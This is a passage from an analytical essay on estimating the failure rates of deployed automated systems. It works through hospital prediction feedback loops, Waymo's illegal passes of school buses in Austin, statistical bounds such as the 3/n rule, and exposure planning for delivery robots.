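The proofs apply to a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In that setting, numerical experiments produced harmful models that passed the first test without assuming extreme treatment effects. The example is hypothetical but medically plausible, because doctors already use prognostic scores to avoid aggressive treatment of some lung cancer patients with a poor outlook. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which caregivers have access to a model and comparing how their patients fare, since this measures harm directly.

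### How preventing deaths can spoil the records

When doctors use a model to identify high-risk patients and give them more care, a successful warning leaves a misleading record. A patient arrives with signs that usually precede death, the model raises an alert, the staff intervene and the patient lives. The hospital's records now link those signs with survival. If a developer retrains the model on these records, it will underestimate the danger of those signs.

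*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) simulated this with 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. The researchers divided the records into ten consecutive periods, trained a model to predict deaths in one period and applied it to the next. They then changed some recorded deaths to survivals, as if staff had acted on a correct warning, and retrained the model on the altered records. They repeated the simulation with different assumptions about the share of correct warnings that prevented a death, ranging from 5% to 75%. An earlier version, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), describes the design in more detail.

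The model was always set to catch 90% of deaths, so any loss of quality appeared as more false alarms. At the 5% level, the share of survivors it correctly cleared fell from 44% to 27% after one retraining. Among 1,000 survivors, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730.

That is a surprisingly large effect for so few prevented deaths, and another assumption may explain much of it. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly judged safe died of neglect, because staff paid them less attention. If the model has to catch 90% of deaths, even a few deaths among patients who look healthy force a developer to make it much more sensitive. The averages over all rounds of retraining fit this explanation, because the loss less than doubled when ten times as many warnings prevented a death. The share of survivors correctly cleared fell from 60% to 48% when 5% of warnings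 prevented a death, and to 41% when 50% did.

The published version covers two further scenarios:

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Retraining a model that predicts deaths | Share of survivors correctly cleared falls by 9% to 39% after one retraining |
| Building a new model for deaths after a hospital has used one for kidney injury | The same share is 8% to 15% lower |
| Using both models at once | Each model's effective accuracy falls by 1% to 28% |

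In the second scenario, preventing kidney injuries also prevented some of the deaths that would have followed, so the first model changed the data for a model that had not been built yet. In the third, treating a patient because of one model's warning changed the patient's condition, so the other model's prediction was out of date. This had little effect when staff acted on 10% of warnings, but at 75% it invalidated more than half of the 23,053 predictions.

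Vaid and colleagues tried leaving treated patients out of the new training data and, separately, giving the model data on which patients had received an intervention. Neither method fully solved the problem. The researchers recommend that hospitals record which predictions staff act on, because without those records nobody can tell a false alarm from a death that staff prevented.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* discusses a more direct remedy, which is to hide the model's output for a few randomly chosen patients and check its accuracy on them. This works, but once doctors rely on a model, hiding its warnings may put those patients at risk.

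### Playing chicken with a car that always stops

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, applies this game to a pedestrian and a car at a crossing, where each wants the other to wait. Today pedestrians usually give way, even when they have the right of way, because a collision is much worse for them and the driver might be drunk or distracted.

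A pedestrian who reasons like this will step out if:

time saved > chance that the car does not stop × harm from being hit

Suppose someone would save a minute by crossing now and regards being hit as 100,000 times as bad as waiting a minute. They will cross only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in 100,000. If human drivers fail to stop one time in 1,000 and driverless cars one time in a million, this person waits for human drivers and walks out in front of driverless cars.

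Because driverless cars reliably stop for people, people step out in front of them more often. Suppose developers recorded human-driven cars and found that somebody stepped out on one trip in 1,000, but the rate for driverless cars is one in 200. If the cars fail in one such encounter in 100,000, the developers will expect one failure in 100 million trips, but there will be five. The cars could still be far safer than human drivers, but by less than the developers calculated.

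Millard-Ball expects slow traffic rather than more injuries, because cars in busy city centres will keep stopping if people can cross at will. For a passenger, this "would be like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children", as quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*. Cities could put up fences and fine jaywalkers, or give the streets to pedestrians and let cars drop passengers at the edge of the centre.

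The model holds only if the car has enough distance to brake, so a pedestrian who trusts it too much can still be hit. People must also be able to tell which cars are driverless, according to The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*. While most cars have human drivers and the two kinds look alike, it is safer to wait for both. Many of today's robotaxis have conspicuous sensors that make them easier to identify, which gives pedestrians less reason to wait.

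### What people have done to robotaxis

Reports of people taking advantage of robotaxis go back several years. *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot* (Herger, 2026) reports that Cruise founder Kyle Vogt had a series of videos of people jumping in front of driverless cars to test them. Herger thinks some may have been drunk. Carscoops' *PSA* (September 2026) warned readers not to test Tesla's Cybercab in the same way.

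Other people want to stop the car or damage it. In November 2026, police and company officials said that a man in Denver had been trapping Waymo cars and throwing cartons of eggs at them, according to press reports relayed by Slashdot in *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that vandalism of a Waymo car in San Francisco left a passenger helpless and in danger. A human driver might frighten an attacker away by edging forward, but a car that will not move towards a person can leave its passenger stuck.

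(Robotaxis can also hold one another up, as they did in the San Francisco blackout.)

These incidents show that some people exploit the cars' caution, but they do not test Millard-Ball's model. The pedestrians in his model want to cross the road sooner, while the man in Denver apparently wanted to stop the cars. The reports also can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is, because people share videos of the most striking cases rather than of ordinary crossings. A proper test would count how often people step out in front of driverless and human-driven cars on the same street, and repeat the count as residents get used to the driverless cars.

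Yarin and Anand (2026), in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, accept that driverless cars crash less than human drivers but argue that a ride can go badly wrong without a collision. For example, crash statistics don't count cases where a car stops for an attacker and stays there.

### Fraud models and the people nobody investigates

A welfare agency knows whether someone committed fraud only if it has investigated that person. If it trains a model on past investigations and then uses the model to choose whom to investigate next, the model helps determine its own future training data.

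From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of breaking the rules, and officials investigated people with high scores. The city had trained the model on more than 12,000 past investigations. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* obtained the model and its training data, and published an analysis of them in 2023.

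Suppose an agency has two groups of 10,000 claimants, A and B, and 3% of each commit fraud. By chance, its past investigations found ten frauds among 200 people in A (5%) and one among 50 people in B (2%). A model trained on these cases ranks A as riskier, so the agency makes all its next 1,000 checks in A and finds about 30 frauds. The agency's estimate for A falls to about 3.3%, which is still above the 2% estimate for B, so it continues to check only A.

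The estimate for A improves every year because the agency keeps collecting data about that group, but the estimate for B never changes. Even if fraud in B rose to 6%, the agency would not find out. An honest person in A has a one in ten chance of being investigated each year, while an honest person in B has none.

Random checks would break the loop. If the agency made 100 of its 1,000 checks in B, it would find about three frauds a year and could correct its estimate. If B's true rate turned out to be 2% after all, the agency would detect only about one fewer fraud a year. It would also investigate some honest people in B, but it already does this to honest people in A.

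Rotterdam's training data made such a loop possible. Showing that one developed would require comparing the people the model selected with a random sample over several years. Such data can also be misleading in the first round, before any loop begins. If officials investigate one group at random and another only after a tip-off, the second group will seem more dishonest even if both behave the same way.

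### Are these effects small in practice?

Many of these effects are probably small. If the bank's predictions had a tenth of the influence assumed earlier, the stable model would predict a default rate of 70.4% and the optimal one 70.8%, a difference hardly anyone would notice. Many models also do not influence the answers they learn from. Vaid and colleagues point out that treatment cannot change a past diagnosis, so a system that detects existing disease, like Google's eye-screening software, does not make its own correct answers wrong, although it can affect the data for models that predict later outcomes.

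Evidence from real hospitals also shows a milder effect than the simulation. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* followed a model that predicts deaths after surgery and found only a modest loss of accuracy from the original model. This is weak evidence about feedback, though, because clinicians used the resulting tool in only a subset of cases, so it had little opportunity to change the records. Girish Nadkarni, who helped to lead the simulation study, said that hospitals should maintain predictive models regularly rather than regard them as unreliable, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*.

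The evidence for concern comes mostly from proofs and simulations. The proofs show that accurate predictions can do harm and that retraining can make the harm permanent, but not how often this happens. The simulations estimate how large the effects are, but the estimates depend on assumptions such as the 1% rate of neglect. Direct observation is strongest for robotaxis, where people have been seen interfering with the cars, but even there nobody has published a rate usable in a risk assessment.

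A small effect may become large as use grows. Danielsson and Shin accept that treating risk as external does little harm in normal markets, and that one trader's decisions barely affect prices. Problems arise when many people follow the same rule. On the Millennium Bridge, engineers later found that the swaying increased only slightly with each additional walker up to 156, but sharply when ten more were added. The bridge would have seemed safe in a trial with 150 people.

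## Estimating how often a generated situation occurs

To calculate a failure rate they can use in a risk assessment, engineers need to know how often the system failed in a situation and how often it encountered that situation. Companies and regulators often have only the failure count, so they divide it by something easier to measure, such as miles driven or the number of users.

### Miles, users and encounters

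A failure rate per mile is the product of two other rates:

failures per mile = encounters per mile × failures per encounter

Failures per encounter is the conditional failure rate. Encounters per mile depends on where and when the cars drive. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 1% of the stopped school buses it meets:

| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stopped school buses met | 10 | 1,000 |
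| Expected illegal passes | 0.1 | 10 |
| Illegal passes per encounter | 1% | 1% |

The rate per mile rises a hundredfold although nobody has changed the software. The rate can also hide an improvement. If engineers halve the number of failures per encounter with a school bus while the company expands into suburbs where those encounters are twice as common, the rate per mile stays the same.

Counts per user also make the failure look rarer, because most passengers never ride while school buses are running. These counts omit the children at risk, who are not users. Their exposure is concentrated because they wait at the same stops every school day.

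A rate per encounter depends on what counts as an encounter. A company that counts every school bus its cameras detect, including moving and parked ones, will report a lower failure rate than one that counts only buses that cars are legally required to stop for.

### School buses in Austin

Timetables largely determine when and where cars meet stopped school buses. Koopman notes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that school districts publish their stops with estimated times, and that the district in Austin, Texas, has apparently had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to deal with school buses, so this is not a clear case of designers dismissing a situation as rare, but it is useful here because somebody counted the failures.

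Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the Austin Independent School District has cameras on all 519 of its buses. The cameras record vehicles that pass while the bus's stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the driver's side, is out. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman says that most reports of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses come from Austin because of these cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing a violation. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the Los Angeles district had no documented incidents, but that means little unless someone there was in a position to record them.

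NHTSA began its investigation with a single video from Atlanta. Because Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA concluded in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that earlier incidents were very likely. Cameras in Austin had recorded several.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | The school year starts in Austin |
| 20 August | Waymo releases software with a fault, which most cars receive in mid-September |
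| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 29 October | Austin ISD, with 12 illegal passes on camera, asks Waymo to act |
| 5 November | Waymo starts installing a fix and tells the district about software updates |
| 14 November | The cameras record the 19th pass |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes installing the fix |
| 1 December | A Waymo car passes a bus that has had its red lights flashing for nearly a minute |
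| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after a remote worker gives it a wrong answer |
| 25 March | A car passes another bus in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the recall worked |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the fault to the August release, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The cars are supposed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

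The release came one day after the start of term. An engineer who saw illegal passes per mile rise that autumn could not have told whether the cars were handling buses worse or meeting more of them. Measuring illegal passes per bus encounter would have distinguished between these explanations.

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Its explanation therefore does not cover at least seven of Austin's 19 passes, assuming each produced a citation. Koopman objects that in many of the videos the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down, which the explanation also does not cover. Blad also reports that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine passes "since May 2025". The fault cannot have caused any that happened before the August release.

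### The wrong answer on 12 January

The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the January case. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

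Three ordinary cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent a remote assistance agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another ordinary car had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody was hit.

The software had stopped correctly and asked a sensible question, so fixing the fault described in the recall would not have prevented this pass. An engineer checking whether the fix worked could leave the case out, but an estimate of how dangerous the service is for children should include it, because the agent is part of the service.

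Waymo was among the companies that refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their remote staff step in, so nobody outside Waymo can calculate how often its staff give such wrong answers.

The NTSB later added the March case to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. As of November 2026, the agency appears not to have published further findings or named a probable cause. Koopman had expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

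### Did the update work?

In a letter to Waymo dated 20 November 2025, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, Austin ISD pointed out that five of the 19 passes came after Waymo's letter about software updates. It concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

Those five passes are weaker evidence than they seem, because some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the last of the 19 was on 14 November. Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November. The pass on 1 December, described in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*, is better evidence because every affected car had the fix by then.

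The district gave its average as 1.5 passes a week. By the middle of January its total had reached 24, which means five more since the fix:

| | Before the fix was complete | After |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 19 August to 14 November | 18 November to 14 January |
| Illegal passes | 19 | 5 |
| Calendar weeks | 12.6 | 8.3 |
| Passes per calendar week | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| School weeks (approximate) | 12.6 | 5.3 |
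| Passes per school week | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The rate of illegal school bus passes fell by 60% counting all calendar time, but by about 37% excluding three weeks of likely school holidays. American schools usually close for about a week at Thanksgiving and two weeks around Christmas, and their buses don't run then.

Accounting for the holidays also makes the drop less convincing. If the fix did nothing, each of the 24 passes was equally likely to happen in any week. The chance that five or fewer would happen in the later period is then 4% if we count calendar weeks, but 24% if we count school weeks. An analyst who forgot about the holidays could report a statistically significant improvement that the data do not support.

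This does not mean that the fix failed, because five events are too few to distinguish a useless fix from one that halved the rate. They do show that it did not eliminate the problem. (Blad gives a total of 23 passes rather than 24, which would leave four after the fix and make the fall look slightly larger.)

NHTSA opened its inquiry, which covers 2,895 vehicles, in November 2026. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the software fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This does not show whether incidents became more frequent, because the counts are not divided by the length of each period. If NHTSA had found 40 incidents in the 12 weeks before the fix and 60 in the 30 school weeks after it, most would have come afterwards even though the weekly rate had fallen from 3.3 to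 2. The totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate the actual rates.

### Thousands of encounters a week

Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that its cars safely dealt with "thousands of school bus encounters weekly across the United States". Calculating a rate per encounter requires this kind of figure, but this one is national, and the camera counts come from Austin.

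Koopman puts Waymo's Austin fleet at 200 cars, or about 6.5% of the vehicles in the recall. If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 9,000, and Austin had a proportional share, its cars met between 130 and 590 school buses a week:

| | 2,000 encounters nationally | 9,000 encounters nationally |
|---|---|---|
| Austin's share | 130 | 590 |
| Failure rate at 1.5 passes a week | 1 in 87 | 1 in 390 |
| Same passes divided by the national total | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 6,000 |

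Dividing failures in Austin by encounters nationwide makes the cars look 15 times safer than they were. The Austin figures are also rough because Waymo has not said what it counts as an encounter. If many of the buses it counted were moving or had their lights off, the true failure rate was higher.

The bus timetable gives another way to estimate the number of encounters, which is the number of stops buses make multiplied by how long each lasts and by how often a robotaxi passes. Suppose school buses make 10,000 stops a day on streets that Waymo serves, each stop lasts 30 seconds, and a robotaxi passes each place once every two hours. The chance that one arrives during a given stop is 30 in 7,200, or 1 in 240. That gives about 42 encounters a day and 210 a week, which is within the range above. The inputs are guesses, but anyone with the district's route lists and the cars' logs could replace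 them with real figures. The logs should also show each stopped bus directly.

### Are robotaxis worse than human drivers?

Waymo believed its updated software did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Koopman thinks the cars were perhaps ten times worse. He divides 24 passes by 200 cars to get 12%, and compares this with about 7,000 citations in a city of 700,000 people, or roughly 1%.

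His comparison is per car or per person, so it doesn't account for how much each one drives. Two million miles a week is between 650 and 1,000 miles for each Waymo car, depending on whether we use the recall's vehicle count or NHTSA's earlier estimate of 2,000. A private car in the United States typically covers a little over 200 miles a week. If encounters rise in proportion to mileage, each robotaxi meets three to five times as many school buses as a private car does, and the gap shrinks from about tenfold to between twofold and fourfold. It could shrink further if robotaxis spend more time on busy city streets, or widen again if they do much of their driving at night.

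Koopman also quotes a district police officer who said that about 98% of drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Waymo received 24 citations, but the comparison is uneven because a fleet that meets hundreds of stopped buses a week has far more chances to offend again than a private driver who meets a few. The better argument against Waymo is that its cars kept failing after the company changed the software, whereas a human driver who has been fined usually knows what to change.

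The district's figures for human drivers are also hard to interpret. Ekbatani reports that illegal passes fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000 after the cameras arrived. But NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* states that the district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August 2025. The 7,000 figure may therefore cover one semester rather than a year, in which case illegal passes may not have fallen.

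### What a clean record proves

A company that finds no failures in a test still cannot conclude that the failure rate is zero. Suppose a car fails in a share p of encounters and each encounter is independent of the others. The chance of no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

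The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n. If the true rate were higher, n trials without a failure would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

| Encounters without a failure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

In early December 2025 the Austin district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a parking lot for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. The company described the session as collecting data on light patterns, not as proof that the fix worked, and a test of that size could have proved little. If the cars had approached a bus 100 times without a mistake, the upper bound on their failure rate would still have been 3%, several times the rates estimated for the streets of Austin. If the true rate were 1 in 140, the cars would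 have had a clean run of 100 about half the time. The district's transport director said that Waymo had "another two or three violations" afterwards.

Data from Waymo's whole fleet could quickly provide much stronger evidence. With 3,000 school bus encounters a week, one week without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1 in 1,000, and ten weeks would put it at 1 in 10,000. Waymo would have to publish the number of encounters and explain how it detects failures, because a car that does not recognise a school bus may not log the encounter.

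If there are failures, the 3 becomes 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 10.5 for five. The rule also works for periods of time. Five passes in 5.3 school weeks give an upper bound of about two a week, which is above the 1.5 a week that Austin recorded before the fix.

Waymo said in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March. That covers roughly 20 school weeks, so the upper bound is 3/20, or 0.15 citations a week. At the old rate in Austin, it would have received about 30. If the statement is complete and the cameras have kept working, this is much better evidence of an improvement than the figures for December and January. But a pass does not always lead to a citation. The earliest incident that Waymo linked to the fault did not, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. The citations could also have stopped because the cars met fewer buses, rather than because they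 became better at stopping.

### Encounters that resemble one another

The 3/n rule assumes that encounters are independent. A robotaxi that meets the same bus at the same stop every morning sees nearly the same road layout, sunlight and parked cars. If it stops correctly on Monday, it will probably do so on Tuesday, so Tuesday's success adds little evidence.

Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

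design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of encounters in each cluster, such as a bus stop, and ρ (rho) is the intracluster correlation, which is 0 if encounters at the same stop are no more alike than encounters at different stops and 1 if they all turn out the same way. Dividing the total number of encounters by the design effect gives the effective number, which is how many independent encounters would be equally informative.

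Suppose a fleet has 3,000 encounters without a failure, 30 at each of 100 bus stops:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective encounters | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 769 | 1 in 256 |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 194 | 1 in 65 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 1 in 33 |

Driving past the same stops more often hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.1, ten times as many encounters at the same 100 stops would raise the effective number of encounters only from 769 to 971, and more encounters at those stops could never raise it above 1,000. Spreading the original 3,000 encounters over 1,000 stops would raise it to 2,500.

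A record with no failures can't show whether failures cluster, so engineers have to estimate ρ from something that varies more, such as how far from the bus the car stops, or from an earlier version of the software that did fail.

The passes by human drivers may be clustered too. On 12 January six vehicles passed the same bus during one stop, and a driver who sees others go by may assume it is all right to follow. The district's 7,000 citations therefore contain less information than 7,000 independent decisions would.

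Cars that run the same software share its defects and can therefore have common-cause failures, so each version of the software also forms a cluster. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. Koopman argues that this record is weak evidence of how the cars later behaved around school buses, because most of those miles were on different software. The August release supports his point because, according to Waymo, a change to one part of the software made the cars worse at something they had previously handled.

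### A hundred hazards or a hundred thousand

School buses are common enough for a large fleet to measure its failure rate in weeks. Many situations in the tail are so rare that even a huge test may never include them. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, shows why the number of such situations matters. He compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, then tests the car for a billion miles in each:

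| | 100 hazards | 100,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| How often the car meets each hazard | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Miles between surprises of any kind | 1 million | 1 million |
| Average appearances of each hazard in the test | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of hazards that appear at least once | Practically all | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after engineers fix every hazard they saw | Practically unlimited | 1.01 million |

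The test produces about 1,000 surprises whether there are 100 hazards or 100,000. Engineers doing the same quality of work solve the problem in the first case, but in the second they fix only about 1,000 hazards and make the car 1% safer. Halving the danger in the second case would take about 69 billion miles of testing. Koopman calculates that one billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

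Engineers can tell which case they are in long before the billion miles are over by checking how often surprises repeat. After 100 million miles, the car has encountered about 100 surprises in either case. If there are 100 hazards, about 37 of those surprises would be repeats, whereas with 100,000 hazards there would probably be none. It is therefore a bad sign if a test programme keeps finding new problems and hardly any old ones, even if the engineers fix each problem within a day.

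Koopman does not claim to know how many hazards real roads contain, and he puts a question mark after "heavy tail" in the title of his slide. His calculation assumes that every fix works and causes no problems elsewhere, an assumption that Waymo's fixes that autumn did not fully meet. It also assumes that each hazard occurs at the same rate after testing as during it. But a car tested where children walk to school may meet very few school buses in a billion miles, then meet hundreds a week in its next city.

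### Testing the rare conditions more often

Simulation allows engineers to create a rare situation as often as they like. Importance sampling is a method for doing this without losing track of how rare the situation really is. They test it far more often than it occurs and then give each test result a weight:

weight = share of real trips with the condition ÷ share of tests with the condition

Suppose one trip in 1,000 includes a stopped school bus, and the car fails at 1% of them. If engineers simulate 10,000 ordinary trips, about ten will include a bus, and the engineers have a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If they put a bus in half of the 10,000 trips instead, they should see about 50 failures. They give each failure a weight of 0.1% ÷ 50%, or 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000, or one failure per 100,000 trips, which matches the true rate.

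DNV, which certifies the safety of ships and industrial equipment, describes a more elaborate version in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. In this method, developed by Dietrich and colleagues, a statistical model first uses early tests to estimate the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. Engineers then concentrate later tests around the likely failures and calculate an upper bound on the overall failure probability, for instance with 99.9% confidence. In simulations of a car following another and of a small drone keeping its height, the method gave tighter bounds than ordinary random testing.

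DNV keeps some tests under ordinary conditions in case the model is wrong about where failures occur. In the school bus example, the 5,000 simulated trips without a bus had no failures, but by the 3/n rule this only limits the failure rate on such trips to 3 in 5,000, which is 60 times the estimated rate of failures at buses. If engineers tested only trips with buses, they would know even less about failures on other trips.

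The weights depend on the assumed exposure. If buses actually appear on three trips in 1,000, the same 50 failures lead to a different result:

| | Exposure assumed by the engineers (0.1%) | Actual exposure (0.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each test with a bus | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Failures per 100,000 trips | 1 | 3 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.7 to 1.3 | 2.2 to 4.0 |

The engineers would report an interval of 0.7 to 1.3, but the true value is 3. With a hundred times as many tests, the interval would narrow to between 0.97 and 1.03, and they would be more confident in an equally wrong answer. DNV acknowledges that the guarantee holds only if the assumed operating conditions are appropriate and the simulator is realistic enough. For environment-generated situations, the assumed exposure is likely to be wrong.

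The simulated failure rate of 1% at buses does not depend on how common buses are. If the engineers publish it separately from the assumed exposure of 0.1%, a school district that counts the buses and finds an exposure of 0.3% can correct the estimate with one multiplication, without running new tests.

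## Finding generated situations before deployment

The school district in the last example could correct the engineers' estimate because it knew where and when its buses stop. A developer can look for this kind of knowledge before deployment, in five steps:

1. List the outside bodies that shape how people will use the system.
2. Ask what each of them produces, and when.
3. Estimate exposure separately for different places and groups of people.
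4. Test situations that occur together and situations that reach many users or machines at once.
5. Decide in advance what to monitor and which results will stop the service.

Each step has precedents, but nobody appears to have tested the five as a package.

### A delivery robot and its town

Suppose a company plans to run 100 delivery robots on a town's pavements, making 14,000 trips a week. The company worries about blockages, failures in which a robot stops where somebody needs to pass and stays there for at least a minute.

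The company first pilots ten robots in the town centre for 15 days in August. The robots make 3,000 trips. They meet household bins that narrow the pavement on six trips (0.2%) and a crowd of children leaving a holiday club on three (0.1%). On 30 trips (1%), they reach a corner without a kerb ramp, the slope that lets wheels move between pavement and road. No power cut happens during the pilot, so the engineers use the electricity company's average rate of power cuts for the town.

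The first two steps of the procedure would give the engineers a table like this:

| Outside body | What it produces | When and where | Where to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council waste service | Bins on the pavement | One day a week on each residential street | Collection calendar |
| Council highways department | Corners without kerb ramps | Always, mostly in the old quarter | Street survey |
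| Schools | Crowds of children and parents | For half an hour after closing, on school days | Term dates and closing times |
| Electricity company | Power cuts | About twice a year, one district at a time | Outage records |

The third step replaces the pilot's percentages with counts:

- Bins: 8,400 of the weekly trips will use a residential street. Each street has bins out from one evening to the next, or a seventh of the week, which makes 1,200 trips. On a quarter of these streets a bin leaves too little room for a robot and a pedestrian, so the robots will meet the situation on 300 trips a week.
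- Kerb ramps: 1,400 trips will be in the old quarter, and 40% of them (560) will include a corner without a ramp.
- Schools: 20 trips each weekday will pass one of the town's four schools just after closing, or 100 a week in term time.
- Power cuts: each cut will affect about 40 working robots, so two cuts a year make 80 encounters, or 1.5 a week.

| Situation | Conditional failure rate | Trips a week, from the pilot | Blockages | Trips a week, revised | Blockages |
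|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 in 10,000 | 13,816 | 1.4 | 13,038 | 1.3 |
| Bins on a narrow pavement | 5% | 28 | 1.4 | 300 | 15 |
| Missing kerb ramp | 5% | 140 | 7 | 560 | 28 |
| School closing time | 10% | 14 | 1.4 | 100 | 10 |
| Power cut | 50% | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 12 | | 55 |

The robots and their failure rates are the same in both estimates. The expected number of blockages is more than four times as high because the pilot took place during the school holidays, in a part of town with good ramps and few household bins.

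Half of the blockages would happen in the old quarter, which has only a tenth of the trips. Missing ramps also force robots and wheelchair users to share the ramps that exist. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) cites earlier research in which a delivery robot blocked a ramp and a wheelchair user could not get back from the street to the pavement.

The engineers should also avoid treating disabled people as one group. *Accessibility for Whom?* (2025) asked people with different mobility aids to judge pictures of pavements. Only 23% of mobility scooter users thought they could get past a cracked ramp that sloped diagonally into the junction, compared with more than half of the people with other aids. If the engineers surveyed only manual wheelchair users, they would therefore overestimate how many of the old quarter's ramps scooter users can use, and underestimate how much it matters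 if a robot blocks one that they can use.

### Situations that occur together

If the engineers multiply the shares for bins and school crowds, they will expect about two trips a week to meet both (14,000 × 2.1% × 0.7%). But two of the four schools are on narrow streets, where bins are still out at closing time on collection day. With five trips past each school a day, ten trips a week meet both. (These trips also appear twice in the table, so its total is slightly too high.)

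The way the engineers describe a combination can also make it look negligible. Suppose each power cut lasts three hours and could begin at any time. On average, power cuts will overlap with school closing time for only four minutes a year. But each overlap lasts about 26 minutes, so the engineers should expect one about every six years, with up to 40 robots standing still as the children come out.

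The estimate for the power cut had the right weekly average but the wrong severity. Five remote workers who each need three minutes to move a robot could clear 40 robots in 24 minutes. If the cut also disables the mobile network, the company has to send people in vans. Two workers who each need ten minutes per robot would take more than three hours.

Robots can lose their connection because of something that happens far away. Koopman and Widen mention a line of Cruise robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco in 2023, reportedly because concertgoers had overloaded the mobile network. The concert was not on the street where the cars stopped, so an engineer who looked only at events along the route would have missed it.

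In September 2026 several delivery robots got in one another's way and blocked a pavement in Chicago, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026). Their operator, Coco, said a "deployment error" had made them change routes simultaneously as they left their station for the day, and that staff cleared them within minutes. Like the problem in the San Francisco blackout, this one would not have shown up in a test of one robot at a time, though it was not an environment-generated situation because the cause was inside the company.

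### When to stop

The fifth step is to choose limits before launch, before anyone has a reason to defend the results. Suppose the company changes its routes in the old quarter and now expects one blockage a week there. It decides to suspend the service in that area if it counts five or more in any week. If its estimate is right and blockages are independent, chance alone will trigger the rule about once in five years. If the true rate is five a week, the rule has an 81% chance of stopping the service within two weeks.

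The power cut needs a different rule, because a weekly count comes too late. The company could stop sending out robots whenever more than five in one district have stood still for two minutes.

The company should also record how often robots encounter each situation, not only how often they fail. If robots encounter bins on 2% of trips instead of the 0.2% in the pilot, the company can discover the mistake in the first week, perhaps before anyone has had to step into the road.

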